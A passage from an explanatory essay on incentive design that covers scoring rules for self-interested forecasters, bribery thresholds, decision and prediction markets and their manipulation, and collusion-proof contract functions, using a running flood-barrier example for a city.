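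Their auction relies on money, a single event and beliefs drawn independently from a known distribution, so it doesn't cover a robot that acts over many steps for owners who can't pay each other. The general results without money are discouraging. Bahel and Sprumont show that if agents privately know both their beliefs and their tastes, every strategyproof rule that always picks a Pareto-optimal plan is a dictatorship. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion when the private information is about utilities, even under the weaker requirement that honesty be best for each agent when the others are honest.

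Rules that give up some efficiency can still use differences in belief. In one of Bahel and Sprumont's rules, each of two agents controls certain states by default, and they swap only if each thinks the other's states are more likely. For the cake, the default could give Alice her favourite outcome if it is green and Bob his if it is red. Both would agree to swap, producing the bet worth 27 to each, and neither could gain by lying. But this rule never splits the cake evenly. If Alice were only 55% sure of red and Bob only 55% sure of green, they would still swap, and each would expect 16.5, less than the 20 from an even split.

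Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, set the stricter requirement that honesty be *obviously* best, meaning that its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of lying. Among rules that always choose a plan if everyone likes it best, only dictatorships meet this requirement.

Alice and Bob can do better than a dictatorship because no plan is ever the favourite of both. The robot could offer them the bet and halve the cake unless both accept. Each should accept if they are more than two thirds sure of their own colour, and neither can gain by answering falsely. With their actual beliefs, both accept and each expects 27.

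A fixed offer misses other worthwhile bets, though. If Bob thought both colours equally likely, he would refuse this one, and both would get 20. Suppose the robot instead used a lottery between two rules. With probability 1/4, it would give Alice the whole cake if it was red and split it if it was green. With probability 3/4, it would split the cake if it was red and give Bob all of it if it was green. Alice would then expect 20.75 and Bob 21.25. The robot would need to know how sure each of them is to find such a policy, which would again give them a reason to misreport it.

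## Payments for accuracy when the forecaster has a stake in the decision

If the city pays a forecaster by a proper scoring rule and she cares only about her fee, she does best to report what she believes. But if she is an engineer who also profits from barriers, a large enough profit can make a misreport worthwhile under any such rule.

### One forecaster with a stake

Suppose the city consults only the engineer. It pays her β times the quadratic score 1 − (o − r)², where r is her report and o is 1 if there is a severe flood and 0 if there isn't. It then spends ℓr on barriers, and she earns C for every euro it spends. If her belief is b, she expects

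β[1 − b(1 − r)² − (1 − b)r²] + Cℓr.

The derivative with respect to r is 2β(b − r) + Cℓ, so her best report is

r = b + Cℓ/(2β).

The city therefore spends Cℓ²/(2β) more than it would on an honest report. The slope ℓ is squared because a steeper decision rule makes misreporting more profitable and also increases the spending that each point of misreport adds.

At €1 million of spending per percentage point, ℓ is €100 million. If the engineer earns 0.1% of the spending and β is €1 million, she reports five points more than she believes. If her belief is 30%, she reports 35%, which costs her €2,500 in expected fees and earns her €5,000 from the extra barriers. The city would have to raise β to €5 million to reduce the misreport to one point. If β were only €1,000, she would report 100% whatever she believed.

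The engineer adds the same five points to almost any belief, so a city that knew her stake could subtract them. Under cheap talk she would respond by adding more, but here she has no reason to, because the subtraction changes neither the cost nor the benefit of an extra point. The subtraction fails only for beliefs above 95%, all of which she reports as 100%. The city could instead reduce her fee by Cℓr, her profit from the barriers. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts with a direct interest in the decision. But both of the city's corrections require it to know C, which the engineer would rather hide.

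### Several forecasters and one budget

Now let n forecasters share the budget, so that each gets β/n times her score, and let the city spend ℓ times their average report. An extra point from one forecaster moves spending only 1/n as much as before, but it also puts only 1/n as much of the fee at risk. Forecaster i therefore still adds C_iℓ/(2β) to her belief, whatever the others report. Averaging these misreports shifts the decision by

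γℓ²/(2βn),

where γ is the sum of the stakes, and a stake in lower spending counts as negative.

If the engineer is the only one of three forecasters with a stake, spending rises by about €1.7 million instead of €5 million. If all three earn 0.1% of the spending, γ triples and the increase is again €5 million. Hiring more forecasters therefore reduces the increase only if the new ones have smaller or opposing stakes.

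The formula ignores the limits at 0 and 1. These limits usually make the shift smaller, because an engineer who believes 98% can add only two points. But they can also create a shift when γ is zero. If a second forecaster has an equal stake in lower spending and subtracts five points, the average of the two reports falls by one and a half points.

### Why no budget is large enough

A larger budget for accuracy payments reduces how far the forecaster's report shifts from their true belief but never eliminates the shift, because with a small enough misreport the forecaster always loses less in fees than they gain from the decision.

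Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no design solves this problem when the stakes are intrinsic, meaning that the forecasters have them from the start. The result holds even if the city adopts a decision rule that differs from the one it would apply to true beliefs, and even with discontinuous payments. For any finite budget and any total stake, however small, there are beliefs and stakes for which every Bayes-Nash equilibrium fails to produce the intended decision. The only exception is a decision that doesn't depend on the reports. The city in this model doesn't know how the stakes are distributed, so it can't subtract their effect.

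For small stakes, the city can miss its intended decision by at least roughly

(1/16) × (γ/β) × sensitivity,

where γ now limits the total size of the stakes, whatever their direction. To define sensitivity, Wüthrich and colleagues imagine the forecasters changing their beliefs one after another, each by no more than a fixed amount. They add up the resulting movements in the intended decision, square the total, and divide it by the number of forecasters, the size of the change and a logarithmic factor. The sensitivity is the largest value that any such sequence can produce. For an average with slope ℓ it is of order ℓ²/n, apart from the logarithm, which is the same dependence as in the formula above.

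Sharp thresholds are especially easy to exploit. Suppose the city builds a €50 million barrier if the average report is at least 20% and nothing otherwise. A forecaster who expects the average to fall just short can change the decision with a tiny misreport. The theorem implies an error of at least one sixteenth of the jump in spending, about €3 million, at any budget and for any positive stake. If spending instead rises gradually between 10% and 30%, she gains much less from a small misreport.

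### Paying where the decision is sensitive

The city can also choose where on the scale its payments deter misreports most strongly. Let G(q) be the fee that an honest forecaster with belief q expects. A small misreport of a given size near q lowers the expected fee by an amount proportional to the curvature of G at q. The slope of G equals the fee after a flood minus the fee after no flood, which must lie between −β and β if fees range from 0 to β. The total curvature is therefore at most 2β. The quadratic score reaches this limit and spreads the curvature evenly. If spending changes with the report only between 40% and 60%, most of this deterrence is wasted on misreports that don't affect the decision.

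Wüthrich and colleagues' *adaptive-payment mechanism* deters misreporting most strongly where the decision is most sensitive to the forecast. It spreads half of the deterrence evenly across all possible forecasts, so that honesty remains strictly best for forecasters without a stake, and allocates the other half in proportion to the slope of the decision rule. With one forecaster and a decision that responds only between 40% and 60%, and evenly within that range, small misreports inside the range cost the forecaster three times as much as under an even spread, while those outside it cost half as much.

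For decisions that respond linearly within some range and are flat elsewhere, the mechanism's distortion scales with the stakes, the budget, the slope and the number of forecasters in the same way as the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor. But the constants differ so much that with 20 forecasters, the guaranteed maximum distortion is about 30,000 times the proven minimum. The theorem is therefore much more useful for showing how the distortion scales than for predicting its size.

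When spending depends on a plain average, a given change in any report has the same effect on spending anywhere on the scale, and the adaptive mechanism reduces to a quadratic score. With the constants that Wüthrich and colleagues chose, the payments leave much of the allowed range unused, so forecasters misreport by six times as much as under the simple scheme above for the same budget. Adapting the payments helps only when the decision is much more sensitive to some reports than to others.

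### Why a briber can be priced out

Someone else may also give a forecaster a stake, such as a construction company that offers experts money for higher reports. In Wüthrich and colleagues' model, the company earns v for every euro the city spends and promises each expert a fixed share of that spending. An expert who accepts behaves as if the stake were her own. But the company has to pay her share on everything the city spends, including what the city would have spent anyway.

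Let A be the spending that follows from honest reports, and let c be the total amount the company promises per euro spent. If spending rises by k for each unit of c, the company keeps

(v − c)(A + kc).

At c = 0 the derivative is vk − A. If vk is no larger than A, every bribe loses money, and larger bribes lose more. Under the quadratic score, k is ℓ²/(2βn), which falls as the budget rises, so a finite budget can make all such bribes unprofitable. No budget can do the same for an intrinsic stake, because nobody has to pay for the forecaster to have one.

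In an example from Wüthrich and colleagues, a city spends between $30 million and $130 million, depending on the experts' average report, and a company earns 5% of the spending. They show that a budget of $100 million divided by the number of experts is enough to prevent bribes, which is $100 million for one expert, $5 million for 20 and $1 million for 100. Suppose 20 experts all believe that a flood is practically impossible, so honest reports lead to spending of $30 million. Promising them a total of 1% of the spending costs the company at least $300,000. The company would break even only if spending rose by $7.5 million, but under the adaptive payments it rises by only $3 million. By the condition above, a quadratic score that uses the full range of fees would need a smaller budget, about $8.3 million divided by the number of experts.

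The guarantee holds only if the city spends a positive amount regardless of the reports. When honest reports would lead to no spending, a small bribe would cost the company almost nothing.

It also depends heavily on the form of the bribe. Suppose the company can see individual reports and offers one of the 20 experts a fixed sum for adding a single point. Under the adaptive payments with a $5 million budget, the extra point costs her about $4 in expected fees. The point also raises spending by $50,000, which earns the company $2,500, so both can gain. Because the expert's loss grows with the square of the misreport, some small bribe is profitable for both at any finite budget. The theorem does not cover such deals, though the city can make them harder by keeping individual reports secret.

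### A simulation based on loans in Uganda

Wüthrich and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with loans, using data from a study they ran in 2021 with a Ugandan university. They lent about $80 each to 79 smallholder farmers in four villages and asked other villagers how likely each farmer was to repay. The villagers gave 340 reports, and 85% of the farmers repaid in full. The study did not use adaptive payments.

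In the simulation, a lender earns 20% interest if a borrower repays and loses the whole loan otherwise. Lending the maximum to everyone earns an average of 2% of the maximum loan. With reports from villagers, the lender can give smaller loans to people the villagers consider risky. The briber, perhaps a friend of the borrower, gets 10% of the loan. The lender sets the payment budget high enough to prevent the bribes the theorem covers.

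| | Profit as a share of the maximum loan | Return on money lent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum loan to everyone | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 forecasters per borrower | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 500 forecasters per borrower | 3.75% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 forecasters per borrower | 4.0% | 5.7% |

Wüthrich and colleagues chose the loan rule separately for each entry in the table, so the highest profit and the highest return come from different rules. Ten forecasters did slightly worse than lending to everyone, but did better once the researchers made loan sizes less responsive to the reports.

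The simulation is weak evidence on whether real villagers would resist a bribe. It assumes that reports are honest because the budget meets the theorem's condition, then calculates how much those reports are worth. It also assumes that each forecaster's errors are independent and average out to zero, which makes large panels very accurate. The actual study collected about four reports per borrower. For the most profitable rule with 500 forecasters, the budget the theorem requires is less than 1% of the maximum loan. On an $80 loan, that is about 75 cents for all 500 people, which would hardly compensate them for the effort of thinking about the question.

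### When the decision determines what can be observed

The city can score every report because the barrier budget does not affect whether the river floods. But suppose it has to choose between a river wall and a restored wetland, and asks the hydrologist how likely each is to keep a district dry for five years. It can then score only her forecast for the project it builds. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that in such cases strictly proper scoring rules generally no longer make honesty optimal, even for an expert with no outside interests.

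Suppose the hydrologist believes that the wall would succeed with probability 60% and the wetland with probability 10%. The city builds whichever she rates higher and pays her the quadratic score. If she reports honestly, the city builds the wall and her expected score is 0.76. If she reports 5% for the wall and an honest 10% for the wetland, the city builds the wetland and her expected score is 0.91. She expects to score higher on the wetland because she is 90% sure it will fail, while she is only 60% sure the wall will succeed. Her false report about the wall can't be checked because the wall is never built.

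One remedy is to leave the choice partly to chance. In a 2011 model by Chen and Kash, which *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) restates, the decision-maker commits in advance to a rule that gives each action a probability based on the reports. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes the scoring: every action must have some chance of being chosen, and the decision-maker divides the score for the chosen action by its probability. The probabilities then cancel out in expectation, so the hydrologist's expected payment is the sum of her scores for both projects, and she can't raise it by steering the choice. But if the city builds the lower-rated project 5% of the time, its overall chance of success falls by 2.5 percentage points in this example, and it has to pay 20 times the usual score whenever it builds that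 project.

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues also consider asking one expert only to recommend an action. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, with a principal who always follows the recommendation. They prove that, apart from the recommendation, a payment can strictly reward honesty only about the outcome's expected value to the principal. Rewarding the expert for predicting anything else about the outcome, such as its variance, would tempt her to recommend actions with predictable outcomes.

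Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every payment rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If the principal offers the shares at rising prices, the expert buys until the price exceeds what she thinks a share is worth, so the number she buys reveals her estimate of the project's expected value. Owning shares also gives her a reason to recommend the best project.

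For a project that either succeeds or fails, one version of this scheme is the quadratic score plus a bonus of one point for success. A hydrologist who honestly reports a success probability of q then expects 1 + q², or 1.36 for the wall and 1.01 for the wetland, so she recommends the wall. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when there are several experts, the principal shouldn't let anyone sell shares short, because someone who profits from failure may recommend a bad project.

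*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows how a principal can choose the best action without randomizing, by making two or more forecasters compete. Their payments add up to zero, and the principal picks the action with the most favourable forecast from any forecaster. Suppose a second hydrologist holds the same beliefs as the first and reports them honestly, and each is paid her own score minus the other's. The first can no longer steer the city to the wetland by giving the wall a low forecast, because her colleague still reports 60% for the wall. She could get the wetland built by reporting 70% for it, but then she would score worse than her colleague.

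Wüthrich and colleagues point out that none of these schemes was designed for experts with private stakes. Paying the expert a share of the gain can still help if the share is large enough. If an engineer would earn €100,000 from the wall but the wetland is worth €5 million more to the city, she will prefer to recommend the wetland only if her share of the city's gain is more than 2%.

### Manipulating a prediction market

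In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay €1 if an event happens, and observers read the price as its probability. A trader who thinks a flood is 30% likely expects to gain 10 cents on each share she buys at 20 cents. The market thus pays her for moving the price towards her belief. If a city bases its spending on the price, a construction company can choose to lose money on trades that move the price away from its own belief.

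Distorting the price slightly has a low expected cost here too. Many online markets use an automated market maker that holds "yes" and "no" shares and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If it holds 1,000 of each, the price is 50%, and a trader has to spend about €106 to raise it to 55%. The trader receives 201 "yes" shares, which are worth €100.50 on average if the true probability is 50%, so the expected loss is about €5. Raising the price to 60% increases the expected loss to about €21. As with the quadratic score, doubling the distortion roughly quadruples the expected loss.

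In a market, unlike in a scored panel, other traders can profit by correcting a price that someone has manipulated. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. In the model, the average target has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it makes informed trading more profitable and so gives people more reason to become informed. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson compares manipulators to noise traders, whose trades carry no information about an asset's value, and says that two laboratory studies confirmed the theory's predictions. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) reports on laboratory markets in which outside observers made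 better forecasts when they could see the prices. When some traders had a stake in the observers' forecasts, they did try to manipulate the prices.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long the effect of a manipulative bet on the price lasts. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets on the platform Manifold to three groups. They bet enough to raise the price by five percentage points in one group and to lower it by five in another, and they placed no bets in the third. Traders on Manifold used a virtual currency that they could convert into donations to charity.

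| Time after the bet | Price gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Traders closed a quarter of the original gap in the first week, but more than half of it remained after 60 days. This contradicts the common view that other traders quickly reverse such bets. In Camerer's earlier racetrack experiment, the effect seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes, but he cancelled his bets and the races were soon over.

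Rasooly and Rozzi's model offers two explanations for the persistence. Traders are cautious and have limited money, so they don't bet enough to restore the old price even if their beliefs haven't changed. In a simulation, 11 such traders undid only about 40% of the push. Traders may also take the new price as evidence and change their beliefs. If they adopt the market price as their belief, they don't correct the push at all.

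Markets with more traders recovered faster. In markets with at least the median number of traders, the gap shrank by 33% in a week, compared with 17% in the rest. It shrank by 47% in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and by 23% in the others, although this difference is only weakly significant. Markets were not randomly assigned to these groups, so other differences between them may explain the results.

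Real money didn't prevent manipulation either. In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets where traders could redeem the currency for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points, spending under $16 on average. The effect shrank, perhaps faster than in the earlier experiment, but was still present six days later.

These results are strong evidence that small pushes to the price can last in small markets, but they do not directly test Hanson and Oprea's theory. That theory says prices become more accurate on average when traders know that someone may be manipulating them, because people then do more research. On Manifold the bets were unannounced, and Rasooly and Rozzi measured whether prices recovered, not whether a known manipulator attracted better-informed traders. A market on one city's flood risk might well have as few traders as those on Manifold. If it does, and the city spends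 €1 million per percentage point, a contractor with a 5% margin would gain €50,000 from each point by which the price is still too high when the city decides.

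## Collusion among forecasters who are paid for accuracy

Forecasters who have no stake in a decision and care only about their fees can also gain by misreporting if they do it together. Suppose the hydrologist, the meteorologist and the engineer believe the chance of rain tomorrow is 40%, 50% and 90%, figures taken from an example by Neyman and Roughgarden. The city pays each of them the quadratic score in its simpler form, which for a reported probability p is 1 − (1 − p)² if it rains and 1 − p² if it stays dry.

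| | Hydrologist | Meteorologist | Engineer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports, rain | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 2.38 |
| Honest reports, dry | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.78 |
| All report 60%, rain | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 2.52 |
| All report 60%, dry | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.92 |

If all three report 60%, the average of their beliefs, their total score rises by 0.14 whatever the weather. At €1,000 per point, the city pays €140 more and learns less about what each forecaster believes.

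The three are sure to earn more in total, but one of them can still earn less than she would by reporting honestly. In dry weather, for example, the hydrologist gets 0.64 instead of 0.84. To make everyone better off, the three can agree that each will end up with her honest score plus a third of the extra 0.14. If it stays dry, the engineer then gives the others about 0.40 of her 0.64. If it rains, they pay her a total of about 0.20.

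### Why any disagreement is enough

The quadratic score deducts the squared distance between the report and the outcome. When forecasters all report the mean of their separate numbers instead, their total deduction falls by the sum of the squared distances between those numbers and the mean, which here is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14. This gain is zero only if they all agree. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, point out that tripling the disagreement between two forecasters makes the gain nine times as large.

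French had noticed the problem in the 1980s for concave scores, under which the average of several reports scores better than those reports do on average. Chun and Shachter prove that it affects every strictly proper scoring rule for an event with two outcomes. The payment if it rains minus the payment if it stays dry increases with the reported chance of rain, so for some report q this difference equals its average over the honest reports. If everyone switches to q, the total payment changes by the same amount whether or not it rains. That change must be a gain, because the rule is strictly proper and someone who believed q would therefore expect the switch to raise the total.

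Under the quadratic score, q is the mean of the forecasters' probabilities. The logarithmic score pays the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under that score, q is found by averaging the logarithms of the forecasters' odds and converting the result back to a probability, so the three forecasters would each report about 64.5%.

### What the city loses

A city that pays quadratic scores and uses only the plain average gets the same estimate as it would without collusion if the coalition reports its exact mean. But Neyman and Roughgarden calculate that any common report from 54.6% to 63.7% guarantees its three members a profit, so the coalition may move the average by several points in either direction.

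Collusion does more harm to other uses of the reports. If the city trusts the engineer twice as much as each of her colleagues, honest reports give it an estimate of 67.5%, while the colluding reports give it 60%. The city also sees a consensus that doesn't exist, so it may be too confident and decide against hiring a fourth expert. It can't learn from the outcome which of the three was most accurate, so any scheme that weights forecasters by their record fails.

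Forecasters often have a good chance to collude. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, note that organisers often have forecasters deliberate in small groups before they report, as the Good Judgment Project did in a US government forecasting competition. Deliberation can improve forecasts, but it also lets forecasters compare beliefs and agree on what to report.

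The forecasters may not know that they are part of a coalition. Chun and Shachter describe a website that collects people's forecasts and promises to pay them what the market would have paid. With the three forecasters above, the website would submit 60% three times. Depending on the outcome, it would receive 2.52 and pay out 2.38, or receive 1.92 and pay out 1.78. Either way, it would keep 0.14 without knowing anything about the weather.

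### Payments that depend on everyone's reports

A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on her own report. Chun and Shachter use a broader term, *contract function*, for any rule that sets each forecaster's payment based on all the reports and the outcome. Forecaster i's payment is Π_i(P; j) when the list of reports is P and the outcome is j. The contract function is strictly proper if honesty is always each forecaster's only best report, whatever the others report.

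A contract function admits *arbitrage* if there are a coalition C and two lists of reports, P and Q, that differ only in the reports of C's members, such that

Σ_{i in C} Π_i(Q; j) ≥ Σ_{i in C} Π_i(P; j)

for every outcome j, with a strict inequality for at least one. P stands for the members' honest reports and Q for what they submit instead. The coalition takes no risk, because its total never falls.

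With two forecasters, the city can prevent arbitrage by paying each her own score minus the other's. Each still does best by reporting honestly, since she can't affect the amount subtracted. The two payments always add up to zero, so the pair can't increase its total.

With three forecasters, the city could pay each one her own score minus the average of the three scores. The payments again add up to zero, so the whole panel gains nothing by colluding, but two members can still take money from the third. If the hydrologist and the engineer both report 65% instead of 40% and 90%, their combined score rises by 0.125. Their combined payment rises by a third of that, about 0.042, and the meteorologist loses the same amount. Chun and Shachter show that in large groups with equal wagers, the most profitable coalition under such rules contains half of the forecasters, because a larger one has fewer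 outsiders to take money from.

They thought it unlikely that any strictly proper contract function could rule out arbitrage. Freeman and colleagues came close with a function that prevents it if every report stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. But they estimate that with five forecasters who must report between 10% and 90%, payments could reach the order of 10¹³. If the city scales the payments down to an affordable level, a panel whose reports average about 50% gets almost nothing, however accurate its members are.

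Freeman and colleagues also tried dropping the requirement that honesty be strictly better than misreporting. Their simplest rule pays everyone the score of the median report. A coalition can raise that score for one outcome only by lowering it for the other, so arbitrage is impossible. No forecaster can gain by misreporting on her own, but she often loses nothing by it, and the rule pays good and bad forecasters the same. A second version adds a larger payment for being on the right side of 50%, which roughly separates good forecasters from bad ones.

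### The contract function of Neyman and Roughgarden

In 2021, Neyman and Roughgarden found contract functions that are both strictly proper and free of arbitrage. With m forecasters, each receives

s(her report) − (m − 1)² × s(average of the others' reports) + α × (average probability the others gave to what happened).

Here s is the quadratic score, 1 − 2e², where e is the distance between the report and the outcome. The first term makes honesty strictly best for each forecaster, because her report doesn't affect the other two.

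The second term removes the profit from averaging. Let e_i be forecaster i's error and T the sum of everyone's errors. The others' average error is (T − e_i)/(m − 1), so multiplying by (m − 1)² cancels the denominator. The first two terms then come to

2(T − e_i)² − 2e_i² + a constant = 2T² − 4Te_i + a constant.

The squares of the individual errors cancel, so the payments to a coalition of c members with a combined error of E add up to 2cT² − 4TE plus a constant. If the outsiders' reports don't change, T changes only when E does, so the coalition's total payment depends only on the average of its members' reports. Members who replace reports of 40%, 50% and 90% with three reports of 60% leave that average unchanged and gain nothing as a group.

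The coalition could still change its average. Without the third term, its total generally rises with its combined error. Reporting a higher chance of rain reduces that error if it rains and increases the error if it stays dry, so the coalition gains in one case and loses in the other.

There is one exception when α = 0. Suppose the engineer is certain of rain, while the hydrologist believes 40% and the meteorologist 50%. If the hydrologist and meteorologist both report 100%, their total is still −6 if it rains, but it rises from 1.6 to 6 if it stays dry. Any pair can gain this way when all the other forecasters rule out the same outcome. The third term prevents this if α is negative or is at least 2(m − 1)² times the number of outcomes, a threshold of 16 for three forecasters and two outcomes. When α is at or above that threshold, a coalition's total rises as its reports move towards what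 happened.

With α = 16 and honest reports, the hydrologist's payment if it rains is

0.28 − 4 × 0.82 + 16 × 0.70 = 8.20.

The meteorologist gets 7.88 and the engineer 6.60, for a total of 22.68. In dry weather, the three get 5.40, 5.48 and 5.80, for a total of 16.68.

| Reports | Total if it rains | Total if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 90% | 22.68 | 16.68 |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 22.68 | 16.68 |
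| 70%, 70%, 70% | 26.22 | 14.22 |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 39.00 | 9.00 |

Reporting the average no longer pays, and raising it to 70% costs the coalition money if it stays dry.

### The size of the payments

If it rains, the engineer earns less than her colleagues even though her forecast was the best. Most of each payment depends on what the others reported. At α = 16, payments range from 3 to 13, a spread of 10 points, and a forecaster's own score accounts for only 2 of those points. With m forecasters and the smallest permitted positive α, the spread is 2(m − 1)² + 2, or 724 points for a panel of 20.

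Adding a constant or rescaling the payments preserves both guarantees but doesn't change this proportion. Suppose the city limits every payment to between zero and €1,000. Under separate quadratic scores, a ten-point misreport costs a forecaster €10 in expectation. Under the arbitrage-free rule, it costs €2 in a panel of three and about 3 cents in a panel of 20. A forecaster with even a tiny stake in the decision would then have a strong reason to misreport on her own. The rule therefore looks practical only for small panels or very large budgets.

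### Coalitions that accept risk

Preventing arbitrage rules out only gains that are guaranteed whatever the outcome. In the table above, having all three forecasters report a 100% chance of rain raises their total by 16.32 if it rains and lowers it by 7.68 if it stays dry. This raises the expected total for anyone who thinks the chance of rain is above 32%, as all three forecasters do.

Neyman and Roughgarden define a contract function as admitting *expected arbitrage* if a coalition can jointly misreport so that at least one member expects the coalition's total payment to rise and no member expects it to fall. Their own contract functions admit it whenever there are more than two forecasters. Even a panel whose members all believe an event has a 50% chance can gain by all reporting 100%.

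*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which α is just below zero. Three forecasters who are all certain of rain would each expect to earn about six points more if they all reported that rain was impossible. When α is negative, the panel's total score rises as its average forecast moves away from the truth, so the members do best by coordinating on a false report.

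He also defines *redistributional arbitrage*, in which members agree on how to divide the total so that none expects to lose and at least one expects to gain. He proves that expected arbitrage always makes such an agreement possible, since the coalition can give each member her honest payment plus an equal share of the change in the total. But his definition is too broad. Two members who disagree about the weather can bet against each other, and both will expect to gain even if they report honestly to the city. The definition would be more useful if it counted only the gains that come from misreporting.

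In 2024, Neyman left open whether any strictly proper rule can prevent expected arbitrage. With two forecasters, paying each their own score minus the other's prevents it, because their total payment is fixed. With larger panels, the median payment also prevents it, though it is not strictly proper. A coalition can't move the median without taking it further from some member's belief, and that member expects the coalition's total payment to fall.

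### Side contracts and their enforcement

Economists have studied similar agreements in firms, auctions and regulation. They use the term *side contract* for a hidden agreement about what to report and who pays whom. Tirole (1985) argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that coalitions can considerably reduce supervision and communication within an organisation.

*Collusion et information asymétrique* (Laffont, 1997) summarises Tirole's 1986 model. A principal hires a supervisor who sometimes finds proof of something an agent wants to hide, such as low production costs. The supervisor can't forge proof but can claim to have found nothing, and the agent may pay for that silence. To prevent this, the principal has to reward the supervisor for presenting proof. The reward must be at least the amount the agent has at stake, divided by the amount the agent must spend for the supervisor to enjoy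 €1. If the agent must spend €2 and has €10,000 at stake, the reward must be at least €5,000. The principal can also reduce the stakes or make bribes more costly.

The forecasters' agreement is worth €140 in total, so they won't collude if they value the time and risk of arranging it at more than that. The city could halve this gain by halving all its payments, but this would also halve the penalty for misreporting alone.

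Tirole assumes that the parties can enforce their side contract even though it is illicit. Laffont calls such assumptions static shortcuts and says only a model of reputation over time could fully justify them. The forecasters' agreement needs enforcement at two points. The engineer has to report 60% although she would expect to score 0.09 more with an honest 90%, and in dry weather she has to hand over most of her fee. The website solves both problems by submitting the reports and making the payments itself.

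### Private information inside the coalition

Colluders may also mislead one another. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) studies agents who can talk and collude but don't know each other's private information. In the model, as Laffont describes it, an uninformed third party designs a side contract for two agents and can enforce it at no cost. The only obstacle is that the agents need a reason to be honest with the third party, and giving them one uses up some of the gain from colluding, much like a transaction cost.

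This obstacle is weaker for the forecasters. Under their agreement, a member who tells the coalition her true belief gets at least her honest score in every outcome, even if her colleagues lie to her. But she may do better by exaggerating. If the engineer tells the others she is 100% sure of rain, her expected score falls by 0.01, but her third of the surplus rises by about 0.02 because the members appear to disagree more. All three then report 63.3% to the city.

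Chun (2011), in *Strictly proper mechanisms with cooperating players*, finds that honesty within the coalition is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium under a few simple assumptions. The crucial one is that each member expects the coalition's average belief to match her own, so she doesn't know in which direction to exaggerate. For this to hold, the engineer would have to be unaware that she is unusually confident of rain. The coalition still profits whether or not its members are honest with each other, so private information mostly affects which false figure the city receives.

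When agents' private information is correlated, a principal can learn something about one agent from another's report. Laffont calls it a paradox that, in models without collusion, even a slight correlation lets the principal take all the profit agents would otherwise make from their private information. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, show that when agents can collude, the principal's share no longer jumps to this level as soon as there is a slight correlation. When agents know a lot about each other, the principal can check their reports against one another more easily, but the agents can also collude more easily.

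### When colluders cannot pay each other

The 0.14 gain depends entirely on transfers. Without them, the hydrologist expects to lose 0.04 by reporting 60%, the meteorologist 0.01 and the engineer 0.09. The forecasters can't compensate each other with favours instead of money, because under separate scores no forecaster's report affects another's payment. A city that could reliably block transfers would therefore not need an arbitrage-free contract function.

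When payments depend on other people's reports, colluders can trade favours instead of money. Laffont describes a model he developed with Meleu in which two agents supervise each other. If both have something to hide, a single telephone call is enough to arrange mutual silence. If only one does, she has to buy the other's silence and risk being caught. The principal may do better to ignore one agent's reports about the other, since that agent then has no favour to offer.

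Neyman and Roughgarden's contract function makes such exchanges possible. With α = 16, all three forecasters expect to earn more if everyone reports 100%, even though they don't pay each other.

| | Expected payment if all are honest | If all report 100% | Gain from then switching back to honesty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist | 6.52 | 7.00 | 0.72 |
| Meteorologist | 6.68 | 8.00 | 0.50 |
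| Engineer | 6.52 | 12.00 | 0.02 |

Each forecaster still does better by breaking the agreement while the others keep it, so they need a way to enforce it. Repeated dealings could provide one, especially if the city publishes the individual reports.

A company that owns all three forecasting services needs neither transfers nor enforcement to make them collude, because it receives every payment. Agents who are paid separately also need neither transfers nor enforcement if they all want to maximise their total payment. Laffont describes a similar case, in which colluding agents know each other's information perfectly. The principal's best mechanism is then the one it would use for a single agent who had all their information and maximised the sum of their payoffs.

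Suppose the owner believes that the chance of rain is 60% and wants to maximize its expected total. Under separate quadratic scores, it does best to report 60% three times. Each report is honest, although the city is wrong to treat them as three independent opinions. Under the arbitrage-free rule with α = 16, the owner does best to report 100% three times, which raises its expected total from 20.28 to 27. With α just below zero, it would report 0%. A rule that protects the city from forecasters who collude to exploit their disagreement can therefore produce much worse reports from forecasters with a common owner. The city could avoid this by paying the owner one quadratic score for one forecast, but it would have to know which forecasters share an owner.

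## Scoring reports against other reports

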